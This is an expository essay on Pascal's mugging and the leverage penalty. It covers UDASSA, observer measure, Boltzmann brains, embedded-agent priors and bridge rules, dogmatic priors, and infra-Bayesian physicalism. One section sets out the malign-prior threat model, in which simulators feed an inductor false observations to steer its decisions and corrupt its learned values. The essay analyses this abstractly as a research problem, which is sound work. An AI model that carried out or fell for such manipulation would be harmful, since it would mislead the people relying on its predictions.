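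This is sensible advice for people, and it explains why a large number should carry little weight when the only evidence for it is someone's word. But it doesn't help an agent that values every life equally and has no leverage penalty. The most it can lose to swindlers is everything it has, and even a tiny chance that one of them is telling the truth about 3↑↑↑3 people outweighs that loss. A defender of the policy can answer that similar agents face the same choice in other worlds, possibly including those that Matrix Lords come from, so a policy of paying could do equally vast harm. That may be true, but the agent would need to compare the two effects almost exactly, because 3↑↑↑3 multiplies any error.

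## Dividing each universe's weight among the observers in it

If the leverage penalty is a correct prior and not just a convenient one, we should be able to say what kind of reality would make it correct. Yudkowsky takes up this question near the end of *Pascal's Muggle*. He worries that the complexity penalty and the leverage penalty might be inconsistent, since they have separate origins, and he looks for one kind of reality in which both would hold.

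### A reality that would make the penalty true

Yudkowsky's sketch borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible universe exists. A universe whose program has description length K gets 2^-K of realness, divided equally among its N causal nodes, so each node gets (2^-K)/N. He calls this realness "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he is confused about it. The usual word is measure, a weight given to each observer or moment of experience, with a finite total.

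Honest Matrix Lords and people who receive their offers certainly exist in this reality, because some program computes them. But a person who decides the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others occupies only a few of at least 3↑↑↑3 nodes. If the chance of being at a node equals its measure, the chance of being at the decisive one is at most the combined penalty, 2^-K/3↑↑↑3. The two penalties are therefore compatible.

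This falls short of showing that they are true. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he was partly looking for a picture in which sums over everything real converge, so the fact that they converge in his picture is no evidence for it. He also draws support from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches, and a conserved quantity (the squared amplitude) divides among them. Perhaps measure divides the same way throughout the multiverse. The comparison supports a fixed total better than it supports equal shares. If a particle has a 90 per cent chance of passing through a filter, the two resulting branches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and someone who gave them equal shares would predict the wrong frequencies.

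### UDASSA

An older theory, now called UDASSA, divides measure unequally. The programmer Hal Finney (2005) stated it in a mailing-list message, *UD + ASSA*. In a fuller version, *Summary of UDASSA*, he traces the ideas to Wei Dai, Schmidhuber and Tegmark. "UD" stands for "universal distribution", which is Solomonoff's prior. Finney applies this prior to every pattern of information, including numbers, universes and observers, and a pattern's measure is the probability the prior gives it.

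The second half stands for "absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The assumption is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with a higher chance of drawing those with more measure.

A program could print an observer-moment directly, but it would have to contain every detail of the experience. Finney strongly suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe where observers evolve and another that selects an observer from it. If the first part takes K bits and the second takes ℓ bits, the program contributes about 2^-K × 2^-ℓ to that measure.

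Weighting observers by the number of bits needed to locate them reproduces ordinary probabilities in simple cases. After a fair coin flip, a description of the observer must include the result. Heads and tails each take one bit to specify, so they are equally likely. If a machine makes a second copy of a person, the two copies have descriptions of about the same length, and together they give that person's experience twice as much measure. Finney accepts that copies count even when they are identical.

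A universe with more copies of an observer therefore gives that observer's experience more measure, much as the self-indication assumption does. But the observers in a universe can't have more than 2^-K of measure between them, however many there are, so the total stays finite.

Finney concedes that his theory seems to imply that you might be a table or the number 3, which has a far shorter description than any person. He answers that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity. We can reasonably use the fact that we are observers as evidence, but then we have to define an observer precisely enough for a program to find one.

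The argument for two-part programs is also incomplete, because it compares them only with programs that print an experience directly. Some other kind of program may be shorter. The shortest program might even use the same bits to specify both the universe and the location, in which case there would be no separate count of bits for the location. The calculations below assume that the two parts can be separated.

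### Equal shares and shares by description length

An observer with location cost ℓ gets a share of about 2^-ℓ of the universe's measure. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most one, so N observers have an average share of at most 1/N. Equal division also gives an average of 1/N, but with location costs some observers get far more than others.

Suppose the program finds people by their order of birth. Specifying the n-th person takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, including the bits that mark where the number ends. For the ten-billionth person, this is about 43 bits. Specifying the first person takes only a few bits, whether the universe contains ten people or 3↑↑↑3.

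Few people can be so easy to find, because there are fewer than 2^L descriptions shorter than L bits. So fewer than one person in a thousand can have a location description more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N bits. For almost everybody, then, the bits needed to locate them reduce their probability by a factor of about N, as a leverage penalty does. Everyone in a finite universe also gets at least a fixed fraction of an equal share, 1/N, because a short routine can count the people and use the next log₂ N bits of the program to choose one.

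Unequal shares are hard to accept as probabilities. Suppose a woman wakes up once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. If it takes one more bit to specify Room 2, she should think she has a 2/3 chance of being in Room 1. Each time she wakes, somebody offers her a bet that wins her $40 if she is in Room 1 and loses her $60 if she is in Room 2. She values it at (2/3 × 40) − (1/3 × 60), or about $6.67, and accepts. Because she accepts both times, she loses $20 overall whenever the experiment is run. She takes this losing bet only because of how a machine happens to number the rooms.

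### A decider who is easy to find

Unequal shares cause a worse problem if the person with the most leverage is also easy to describe. The following calculation is informal and does not come from the work on UDASSA.

Consider a series of universes, one for each whole number m from 2 upwards. Universe m has m↑↑↑m inhabitants. The first of them has had exactly the agent's experiences so far and stands in front of a switch. If she presses it, all m↑↑↑m inhabitants will have happy lives worth one unit of utility each. If she doesn't, their lives will be worth zero. As in the happy-lives family, everything in the program except m, including the record of the agent's experiences, takes a fixed number of bits, C. Universe m therefore has a weight of about 2^-C/(m(log₂ m)²).

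With equal shares, the first inhabitant gets 1/(m↑↑↑m) of this weight. Pressing the switch adds

2^-C/(m(log₂ m)²) × 1/(m↑↑↑m) × m↑↑↑m = 2^-C/(m(log₂ m)²)

to expected utility. These terms have a finite sum.

With shares by description length, the words "the first inhabitant" translate into a fixed number of bits, a, which does not depend on m. Her share is at least 2^-a, and pressing the switch adds at least

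2^-C/(m(log₂ m)²) × 2^-a × m↑↑↑m.

Ignoring the constant factor 2^-(C+a), the term for m = 2 is 4/2 = 2. The term for m = 3 is a power tower of more than seven trillion threes, divided by about 7.5. The terms grow without limit, so the sum diverges.

This is consistent with the averaging argument, which assumes that the agent is equally likely to be anyone. The average leverage in each of these universes is only one life per person, but the first inhabitant has all of the leverage and at least 2^-a of the universe's weight. The expected leverage is therefore at least 2^-a × m↑↑↑m.

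Excluding universes where the first inhabitant is the decider wouldn't help. Given a computable test for what counts as a person and a life, a program can go through a finite universe, calculate for each person how many lives would change if that person chose differently, and select the person with the most leverage. The program's length doesn't depend on the size of the universe, so a fixed number of bits is always enough to pick out the most influential person.

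A defender could require every description to give plain coordinates, which would rule out searching for the most influential person. But the person at the first coordinate would still have a short description. If the defender also requires all coordinates to have equal length, the observers again get equal shares.

### Being someone and caring about someone

So far, measure has been the probability of being someone. It can instead represent how much an agent cares about someone. On this reading, all the universes exist, and the agent chooses on behalf of everyone who has its experiences rather than asking which of them it is. It weights every affected life by that life's measure.

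If the shares are equal, both readings give the same answer. Suppose one person decides the fate of N lives in a universe with about N nodes. On the probability reading, the agent has a 2^-K/N chance of being that person, and each of the N lives counts fully, so the decision is worth 2^-K. On the care reading, that person certainly exists, and each of the N lives counts for 2^-K/N, so the decision is again worth 2^-K. The agent has to choose one reading, because discounting both its chance of being the decider and the importance of the lives would apply the same penalty twice.

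The readings give different answers when shares depend on description length. In the example with the switch, the lives in universe m have a combined measure of at most 2^-C/(m(log₂ m)²), no matter who holds the switch or how easy she is to find. Pressing the switch can't do more good than that in universe m, so the sum over universes converges.

This works in general. Suppose each moment i has a measure w(i) and a value v(i) between −1 and 1, and the total value of reality is the sum of w(i) × v(i). The measures add up to at most one, so the total also lies between −1 and 1. The agent's utility function is therefore bounded, even though it adds up the values of separate moments, and expected utility converges under any prior. The care reading thus avoids the mugging by changing what the agent values, and it no longer needs a special prior.

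This limits what the mugger can offer. Suppose 332 bits are enough to specify an agent's universe and its location there. The agent's measure is then at least about 10^-100, and everything else has at most about 10^100 times as much. A mugger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 lives that each matter as much as the agent's own is claiming more measure than exists. But he can still promise the equivalent of 10^90 such lives, and an agent that gives this a probability of 10^-50 would have a strong reason to pay.

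Caring in proportion to measure also has drawbacks, which depend on how the measure is shared. Under description-length shares, a man could make his life more important by putting a giant arrow in orbit that points at his house, since a shorter program could then find him. His town would count for more than a town without an arrow, even if, as a defender might say, the arrow raises his neighbours' importance by almost the same factor and so hardly affects choices between him and them. The people in the other town can suffer just as much, and it is hard to see why anyone should care less about them because they are harder to find.

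Equal shares treat all nodes alike, but they make each universe's importance depend on the average value of its nodes. A universe with N nodes has a total value of 2^-K times the sum of their values divided by N. Adding people whose lives are good but below the average would therefore count as making things worse. Even a machine that kept counting long after everyone had died would add nodes with no value and so make all of human history matter less. Description-length shares avoid this last result, because a machine in the distant future need not make earlier people harder to find.

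Another question is whether measure is a feature of reality or only of the agent's preferences. If it is a feature of reality, the agent should give some probability to its not existing, and so needs preferences for that case too. If every life counts equally in that case, the sum diverges again. If measure is only a preference, the agent has to explain why an experience matters more in one part of reality than an identical one does elsewhere. The best reply is that nobody can give equal positive weight to infinitely many lives and still have a finite total, so an agent that adds up their value needs some weighting. This is a good argument for having a measure, but it doesn't favour any particular one.

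The care reading has an advantage when people are copied. Suppose a machine copies a woman on Monday and copies the copy on Tuesday, so that there are three of her on Wednesday. On Sunday, she asks how likely she is to be the original on Wednesday. The answer is 1/3 if she counts the people who will exist then, and 1/2 if she imagines an even chance of becoming the original or the copy each time she is copied. UDASSA assigns a measure to each person's experience on Wednesday, but it has no rule that connects those experiences to hers on Sunday. If she cares about observer-moments in proportion to their measure, she can decide how to prepare for Wednesday without settling the question.

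### Infinite universes

A universe's weight cannot be divided equally among infinitely many observers, because the shares would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero. Yudkowsky recognises this and suggests that either only programs with finitely many nodes exist, or some other rule divides the weight among infinitely many nodes. The first option would rule out an infinite universe without considering any astronomical evidence.

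If we take larger and larger finite samples, the proportions they settle on can depend on the order in which we count. Suppose infinitely many people wake up in red rooms and infinitely many in blue rooms. If we alternate between red and blue rooms, half of the people we count are in red rooms. If we count two red rooms for every blue one, the proportion is two-thirds, even though we still reach every room eventually. Counting outwards from a point in space is a more natural order, but the proportion may still depend on the shape of the region, or it may never settle.

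Description-length shares have a finite sum even if the list of observers never ends, for example when the n-th observer's share is proportional to 1/(n(log₂ n)²). This is an advantage over equal shares, but it doesn't limit leverage. If the n-th person decides the fate of a separate group of n↑↑↑n people, the expected leverage is infinite on the probability reading, while on the care reading all these groups together have no more than the universe's finite measure.

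However, a list of observers needs a starting point, and an infinite universe that is the same everywhere doesn't have one. If no place is easier to specify than any other, no finite description can pick one out. A program that computes such a universe has to start somewhere, and observers near that point can be described briefly. But another program could compute the same universe from a different starting point. We could restore finite shares by treating each combination of a universe and a starting point as a separate hypothesis, but the observers' shares would then depend on their distance from a point that has no physical significance.

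Real universes may contain irregularities that serve as landmarks, such as an unusually large black hole. UDASSA gives somewhat more measure to people near a landmark if the landmark has a short description. The effect may be small, because a program would have to define a black hole rather than just name it.

### Boltzmann brains

An endless universe might produce only finitely many ordinary people but infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Some would have exactly the experiences you are having now. If each of these brains counted as much as an ordinary person, you would almost certainly be one of them. Your memories of studying physics would then be false, and you would have no reason to believe the theory that predicted the brains.

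Giving smaller shares to observers whose locations take more bits to specify could solve this problem. Suppose we number the places and times in the universe outwards from its beginning, and one in every D contains a Boltzmann brain with your experiences. If position n gets a share of 1/(n(log₂ n)²), the brains at positions D, 2D, 3D and so on have a combined share of less than 1/D, even though there are infinitely many. D is enormous because chance has to get every detail of the experience right. If the experience contains a billion bits, D is roughly 2 to the power of a billion. Specifying the location of an ordinary person in the first 10^200 positions takes at most about 680 bits, so that person has a share of at least about 2^-680, which is vastly more than all the brains have together.

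We can see why by imagining a library that holds every possible book of a certain length. Each book's catalogue number has to be about as long as the book itself to distinguish it from all the others. An author's manuscript on a desk by the entrance is much easier to find. The comparison assumes that ordinary observers are near the entrance. This is plausible if they live soon after a simple beginning, but much less clear in a universe with no beginning.

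This also removes a protection against the mugger. The listener in *Pascal's Muggle* doubts her senses partly because Boltzmann brains should greatly outnumber people with influence over 3↑↑↑3 lives. But if a person who really has that influence has a short description and the brains have very long ones, the brains' greater number no longer matters. A listener who uses UDASSA to decide what to believe can dismiss the Boltzmann brains, but she can also more easily believe that 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on her.

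### Computers with thicker wires

Suppose a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick is simulating a person. An engineer could split it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the same simulation. If the two thin computers together count for more than the thick one did, splitting it creates value, and we have to say when. The value might appear when the layers stop touching, become able to run independently, or first differ in some detail. None of these points seems important enough to create another person's worth of value.

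UDASSA can avoid the question by counting the thick computer twice from the start. If descriptions point to atoms, one description can point to the person's simulation in the upper layer and another of equal length to the simulation in the lower layer. Separating the layers preserves both descriptions, so the total weight doesn't change. Giving each causal node an equal share leads to the same conclusion if the thicker circuits contain twice as many nodes.

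People on thick computers therefore matter more. If you lived on the two-atom computer, you might have to choose between moving to a one-atom computer and tossing a coin, with your simulation shut down if it lands tails. Moving would halve your measure for certain, and the coin toss would halve it on average. If you valued your life in proportion to its measure, you would be indifferent. Most people would much rather move, since they wouldn't notice any difference afterwards.

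UDASSA can give less strange results if its programs describe locations differently. A program could find your computer at some earlier time and then follow it. If the computer loses a layer, the instructions for following it still work, and you keep nearly all your measure. If the computer separates into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the measure and the total still doesn't change. Thickness by itself no longer matters. This seems a better answer, but it is correct under UDASSA only if following a computer takes fewer bits than pointing to its atoms, and nobody has worked out which description is shorter.

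### Shares on different universal machines

The answer may also depend on the universal machine. If translating between two machines takes 100 bits, switching machines could change the relative measures of two observers by a factor of 2^100 or more. This does little harm when predicting observations, because evidence soon outweighs a hundred bits. But no evidence can correct the shares of two observers who have exactly the same experiences. If identical people wake up in a long row of rooms, one machine might number the rooms from the left and another from the right. The person in the leftmost room would then have the largest share on the first machine and one of the smallest on the second.

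The divergence in the example with the switch doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Another machine may need more bits to specify "the first inhabitant", but the number is fixed and m↑↑↑m still outgrows it. On the care reading, the total is finite for every machine, though whose lives make up most of it may depend on the machine.

Equal division avoids this dependence within a universe, since everyone's share is 1/N whichever machine we use. But N depends on what counts as a node. We can describe a working computer as a sequence of calculations or as the movements of all its electrons, and the second description has many more nodes. If we use the finer description for the whole universe, a hot star may have many more nodes than a thinking brain, and the brain's share will shrink even though nothing in the universe has changed.

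## What an agent inside the world must specify to have a prior over universes

To use any rule for dividing a universe's weight among its observers, an agent must already have a list of possible universes and be able to find itself in them. Solomonoff's method requires neither, because its agent is outside the environment and only predicts the next bit.

Soares breaks this set-up into three choices. An environment is any computer program that outputs a string of bits. The agent's score in an environment is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred, so it loses little by giving the right bit a probability of 0.9 and a lot by giving it 0.01. Its overall score is the sum of its scores in all environments, each weighted by the environment's simplicity. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every program, discards those that output a wrong bit, and predicts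 from the weights of the rest. Soares thinks it is not yet clear how to make any of these choices for an agent that is computed by its own universe.

### Which universes could contain the agent

Testing an embedded agent on every program would be strange, because almost none of them contain it. We could keep only the programs that do, but Soares notes that it has been difficult to define when a program contains an algorithm. A computer adding two numbers is a pattern of changing voltages that we interpret as steps of a calculation. Under a sufficiently elaborate interpretation, the air molecules in a room also add two numbers. If we instead require an exact match with a blueprint, a computer with one faulty transistor may no longer count as adding.

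The averaging argument depends on what counts as a copy of the agent. Under the generous definition, a universe full of gas is full of copies of the agent, and almost none of them control anything. Under the strict definition, the agent may occur only once, at a switch that decides the fate of everybody else, so there are no other locations to average over.

### Accuracy when the world can change the agent

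A Solomonoff predictor can't influence the next bit, so it can only score well by predicting well. An embedded agent could cover its camera and predict darkness with near-perfect accuracy. It could also build a new sensor, which would give it more to learn and more to get wrong. A scoring rule has to specify whether either counts as success.

Soares illustrates a related difficulty with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take them all, which requires an enormous amount of computation to reverse a hash. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Standard theories describe an agent as a function from its observations to its next action. But an agent that already had the solution in memory would get ten prizes, while one that had to compute it would overheat and get none, even though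 both choose the same action. A leverage calculation that counts only the effects of an agent's actions would miss the effects of its computation, such as this heat.

The scoring rule also affects how an agent should reason about its copies. Suppose N people with identical experiences each face a switch, and only one of the switches works. If we add up everyone's logarithmic scores, the best probability for each person to assign to "my switch works" is 1/N, which agrees with the leverage penalty. If we score only the person whose switch works, because only that person's beliefs have consequences, the best probability is 1. We therefore have to decide whose predictions count before we can justify the penalty by asking which prior predicts best.

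### An inductor that rules out its own existence

Limiting the agent's computing power makes Solomonoff's method more realistic. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between one observation and the next. Running all of these programs takes the inductor more than t steps, so the universe that computes the inductor must also take more than t steps. The inductor therefore excludes that universe and gives zero probability to its own existence.

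Raising the limit doesn't help, because the number of steps the inductor may need rises with it. With programs of up to 100 bits and a limit of a million steps, the inductor may need about 10^36 steps for each observation. With a limit of 10^36 steps, it may need about 10^66.

Such an inductor might still predict its observations well, because a smaller program can sometimes reproduce them without computing the inductor. But it can't consider what would happen if somebody took it apart, or believe in a world where 3↑↑↑3 people live out their lives between two of its observations. The rule that prevents this belief protects it from some muggers, but also makes it deny its own existence.

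An embedded agent thus has to give positive probability to universes that it cannot compute. This requires reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. An agent might know the complete laws of a universe without knowing whether anyone in it will ever press a certain switch, just as a person who knows all the rules of chess may be unsure whether White can force a win. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of a belief held with certainty. In 2015, Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed. Researchers have since developed algorithms called logical inductors, whose probabilities for unproved statements become reliable in the long run, but that guarantee is of limited use for a single decision.

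Leverage is one of the things an agent would have to estimate in this way, since no program can calculate it for every hypothesis. Suppose an agent thinks that a hypothesis is equally likely to give it leverage over one life or over 3↑↑↑3 lives. If it applies the leverage penalty to each case separately, the payoff and the penalty cancel in both, and the average is one life. But if it averages the penalties (about 1/2) and the payoffs (about half of 3↑↑↑3) first and then multiplies the two averages, it gets about a quarter of 3↑↑↑3, so the penalty no longer offsets the large payoff even though both averages are correct.

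### Bridge rules

Soares also asks how to measure simplicity over possible realities. For an embedded agent, this means measuring the simplicity of both the physics and the bridge rule that picks out the agent's observations. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* lists finding reasonable priors for bridge rules as an open problem in designing a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world.

Suppose a robot sees everything turn red at noon each day. One hypothesis has a complicated physical law that turns the world red at noon and a simple bridge rule that the robot sees the colours that are there. Another has simpler physics and a bridge rule with an exception that makes the robot register every colour as red at noon. The two hypotheses fit the robot's experience equally well, but only the first implies that anyone else would see red.

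An agent can compare such hypotheses only if it knows how much to penalize each kind of complexity. If bridge rules carry no penalty, the agent could conclude that the universe is a single pebble, with a long rule that matches the vibrations of its atoms to the agent's experiences. If the penalty is too high, the agent will favor worlds made of objects that correspond directly to its experiences, and so assign little probability to other people existing or to being able to influence them. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger worries that we might not get the relative penalties right.

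Very large universes limit how lightly a prior can penalize long bridge rules. Picking out one of N unremarkable people takes log₂ N bits. If the prior counted only half of those bits, each person would get a share of 1/√N, and the shares would add up to √N. The weights of universes with populations such as m↑↑↑m would then have no finite sum. If the prior counted the bits twice, the shares would add up to only 1/N, and the agent would be reluctant to believe in large populations even if it had no influence over them.

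### Why leverage depends on the bridge rule

The same physics can give an agent very different amounts of influence. For example, a robot might be at a switch that decides the fate of N people, each of whom is watching the picture from the robot's camera on a screen. An agent has seen only this picture. One bridge rule identifies its observations with the signals in the camera, and N others each identify them with the signals in a different screen. The agent's decision affects N lives if the camera rule is correct, and nobody if one of the screen rules is correct. These rules agree about everything the agent has seen so far and differ only about later observations, such as what it will see if the broadcast fails.

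Before the agent can calculate a leverage penalty, it has to know which of these rules its prior allows. If the prior allows all of them and gives them equal weight, the agent has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being at the switch. If an observation has to be a signal that feeds into a decision about the switch, only the camera qualifies, and there is no penalty. If the prior favors shorter descriptions, "the camera" and "a screen" may get about the same weight because they are about equally long. The weight of "a screen" is then divided among the N particular screens, so the agent has roughly an even chance of being at the switch.

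Bensinger mentions leverage penalties as a separate approach to the problem of priors. They may be harder to separate from naturalised induction than this suggests, because the bridge rules in the example determine the size of the penalty, which ranges from none to a factor of N + 1.

A complete hypothesis must also connect the agent's decisions to physical events. In a universe with fixed laws and a fixed starting point, physics determines what the agent will do. Leverage is the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and the laws alone don't specify how to make that comparison.

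Bensinger argues that an agent needs bridge rules even if it has a complete physical theory and its observations are themselves physical events. He says that perceptions and beliefs have different functions, and that an agent with no link between them would collect data without ever revising its beliefs. The only approach he knows of that might avoid bridge rules is updateless decision theory, in which the agent never revises its hypotheses and instead chooses in advance a plan that assigns an action to every possible input. He didn't feel he understood the theory well enough to judge whether it solves the problem. An updateless agent still has to work out which physical processes in each universe carry out its plan, because otherwise it can't tell how many lives the plan affects.

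### Universal machines with a lasting bias

The lengths of the physics and the bridge rule depend on the universal machine. This does limited harm to prediction. The number of errors that Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length, so changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, which must act as well as predict, has no such guarantee.

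"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and any ordinary universal prior. The construction adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to "hell", where its reward is zero forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, for some small ε.

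An obedient agent sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so nothing it sees can lower the threat's probability, which stays at 1/(1 + ε). Rewards are scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1, and a disobedient agent gets nothing unless the threat is false, so the expected value of disobeying is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent will do nothing for as long as it expects this to earn more than one per cent of the maximum. In another example, an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and it sticks to a dogmatic policy that is right about every third bit, although guessing at random would be right half the time.

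Rathmanner and Hutter's suggestion that natural machines have short translators between them does not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but a policy of doing nothing has a short description.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions at each. Every program begins with m bits that say which of the agent's actions to reverse. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every policy is equally good. The machine that defines this prior needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a limit on translators would exclude it if the agent lives long enough.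 But such a limit is defined relative to a reference machine, which we would still have to choose. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but failed because the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

A mugger's threat works much like the dogmatic environment, because an agent that always pays never finds out what would have happened if it had refused. When rewards can't exceed 1, the threat works only if the agent assigns it a high probability, but when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, a tiny probability is enough, whichever machine the agent uses.

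A leverage penalty removes the effect of the large number, but the choice of machine then matters. Paying the mugger his five dollars is worth about 2^-K lives, where K is the length of his story in bits on the chosen machine. A machine that shortens the story by 100 bits can raise that value from about 10^-30 lives to about one life. Evidence may never correct this bias, because the agent has no observations of the people in a Matrix Lord's universe.

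### Priors that a computer can use

Two defenses of Solomonoff's prior don't work together. Its defenders answer complaints about the choice of machine by saying that any two versions of the prior will almost certainly come to agree as evidence accumulates. They answer the complaint that no computer can calculate the prior by saying that a computer can approximate it, but the approximations need not come to agree.

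The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a program can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit that is less likely under the prior. The sequence is therefore computable, but the prior gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2. This means the first n bits have a probability of at most 2^-n, and the whole infinite sequence has a probability of zero.

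Another approximation might give that sequence a positive probability and rule out one that the first approximation allows. Two agents with these priors may never agree, and each prior gives some probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. It is doubtful whether a physical machine can have a prior that it can neither calculate nor act on, which weakens the defence that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximations are only tools for reporting it.

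A computable prior gives zero probability to some computable worlds, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it. That doesn't solve the problem of large payoffs, because a computable prior can still have an infinite expected population. For example, the prior that assigns probability 2^-m to a population of m↑↑↑m people is easy to compute.

The method of approximation can also determine whether an agent takes vast payoffs seriously. An agent that stops running each program after a fixed time would never discover the large populations that some programs create later, but an agent that reasons about programs without running them might. If the two agents disagree only about people whom neither will ever observe, further evidence won't resolve their disagreement.

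### Simulators who choose the agent's observations

A simplicity prior also includes worlds where somebody produces the agent's observations on purpose. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such worlds could dominate Solomonoff's prior. Suppose, with made-up figures, that describing our physics takes 1,000 bits and locating the agent's camera takes another 400. Another universe also takes 1,000 bits to describe, and it contains a civilisation that wants to influence decisions elsewhere. This civilisation writes imitation camera footage in a place that takes only 20 bits to find. It doesn't know which camera the agent will use, so it divides its efforts among 2^100 cameras on which important decisions depend.

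The false explanation of the agent's footage then takes 1,120 bits, compared with 1,400 for the true one, so it starts out 2^280 times more probable. The simulators can keep this advantage by imitating the footage accurately until an important decision comes up, and only then showing the agent whatever suits their purposes.

Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, traces the simulators' advantage to an "anthropic update". The simulators use the fact that somebody will feed the footage to an inductor with a particular prior. Solomonoff's method cannot use this fact, but a naturalised prior might be able to. In the example, if such a prior covered only the 2^100 cameras that matter, locating the right one would take 100 bits instead of 400. The true explanation would then take 1,100 bits, and the simulators would lose their advantage.

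Taylor doubts that this would be enough. Suppose people ask a naturalised inductor to predict what somebody in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. Aliens could guess the data the inductor has received, build many inductors like it, and feed each of them this data followed by a manipulative message. If they built enough, most inductors with this data would belong to the aliens, and an inductor that assigned equal probability to being each of them would predict the aliens' message. Dismissing simulations as unreal wouldn't help, because a civilisation with many galaxies could make "zoos", physical planets like Earth, and tamper with what the person in the room writes.

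One possible remedy is to give more weight to inductors with more influence, since a natural Earth should affect more of the universe than a zoo. This is compatible with a leverage penalty, though it sounds like the opposite, if influence affects the agent's decisions and not its beliefs. Suppose one natural Earth affects 10^30 lives, while each of a billion zoos affects 10^10. An agent should believe it is in a zoo. But all the zoos together affect only 10^19 lives, so it should act as if it were on the natural Earth.

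A reply to the post also argues that an agent with the right utility function needs no separate weights for importance. The reply adds that this may only move the problem to the utility function. If the agent has to learn that function by observing people, simulators who can corrupt its predictions about people can also corrupt its values.

Taylor was pessimistic about importance weights, and reports that Christiano was too. We would need to know what is important before the agent can learn anything about the universe, and the aliens could exploit any mistake. For instance, they could give their zoos control over a worthless region of space that the agent considers valuable. A mugger who offers control over 3↑↑↑3 lives uses similar bait.

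A speed prior might penalise the zoo hypothesis for all the computation around each zoo. Taylor suspects that the hypothesis could avoid this penalty by using abstract reasoning to predict what aliens would do, without computing their universe in detail. Another reader asked how it could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them. A rough prediction of their message might take much less computation than a full simulation. The whole argument depends on description lengths that nobody knows how to calculate, so it is hard to say whether the prior would favour simulators.

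### Universes that no program computes

The discussion so far has assumed that every possible universe is the output of some program. Soares notes that present-day physics seems to be computable to any finite precision. But the world once looked Newtonian to scientists, and an ideal reasoner should be able to cope with the kind of surprise they had when it turned out not to be. Bensinger gives time travel and hypercomputation (computation that no ordinary computer could carry out) as examples of exotic physics that a prior may need to cover.

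An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior might find a box that lights up green when given a program that halts and red when given one that runs forever. No program can reproduce all of the box's answers, so the true hypothesis has zero probability under this prior. The agent can still predict the answers well. If it knows how many of the first million programs halt, it can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and it then knows that the others never will. This number takes only about 20 bits to write down, so a short program can predict the first million answers. The agent will have to replace this program later, and it will never arrive at the true hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is simple.

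This hardly affects the agent's predictions, but it could affect its decisions. Someone could use the box to calculate a Busy Beaver number and then create that many people. An agent that gives zero probability to such a universe will ignore those people, no matter how many there are or what it observes.

We could include these universes by measuring description lengths on a universal machine that has the box attached. Kraft's inequality still holds, so the weights have a finite sum, and the leverage penalty still cancels the payoffs as long as every population is finite. But the new machine can't determine which of its own programs halt, and a universe might contain a more powerful box that can. If we attach that box too, the same problem recurs. Wherever we stop, the prior gives zero probability to some universe that would have a short description on the next machine.

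## Two formal theories of agents inside their world, and what they say about payoffs

Two groups have worked out detailed theories of how an agent inside its universe could reason and act. The older theory, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, describes an agent that finds itself by working out where the universe runs its program. The newer one, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025), describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Both theories keep payoffs within fixed limits, so neither solves Pascal's mugging. They still matter for the leverage penalty, because they give exact answers to questions it depends on, such as whether the number of copies of an agent makes a difference.

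### Sets of distributions in place of one prior

An agent smaller than its universe can't store a complete description of it, so the true hypothesis will often be missing from the hypotheses the agent considers. In Daniel Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives an example of the harm this can do. An agent sees one bit a day. It has the right hypothesis about even days, but the bits on odd days follow a pattern it has never considered. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis depends on how well it predicts all the bits together, so bad predictions on odd days can stop the agent from ever learning the rule for even days.

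Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel build on, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. One hypothesis can then specify the even bits and leave the odd ones completely open. The agent evaluates each action by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least that well.

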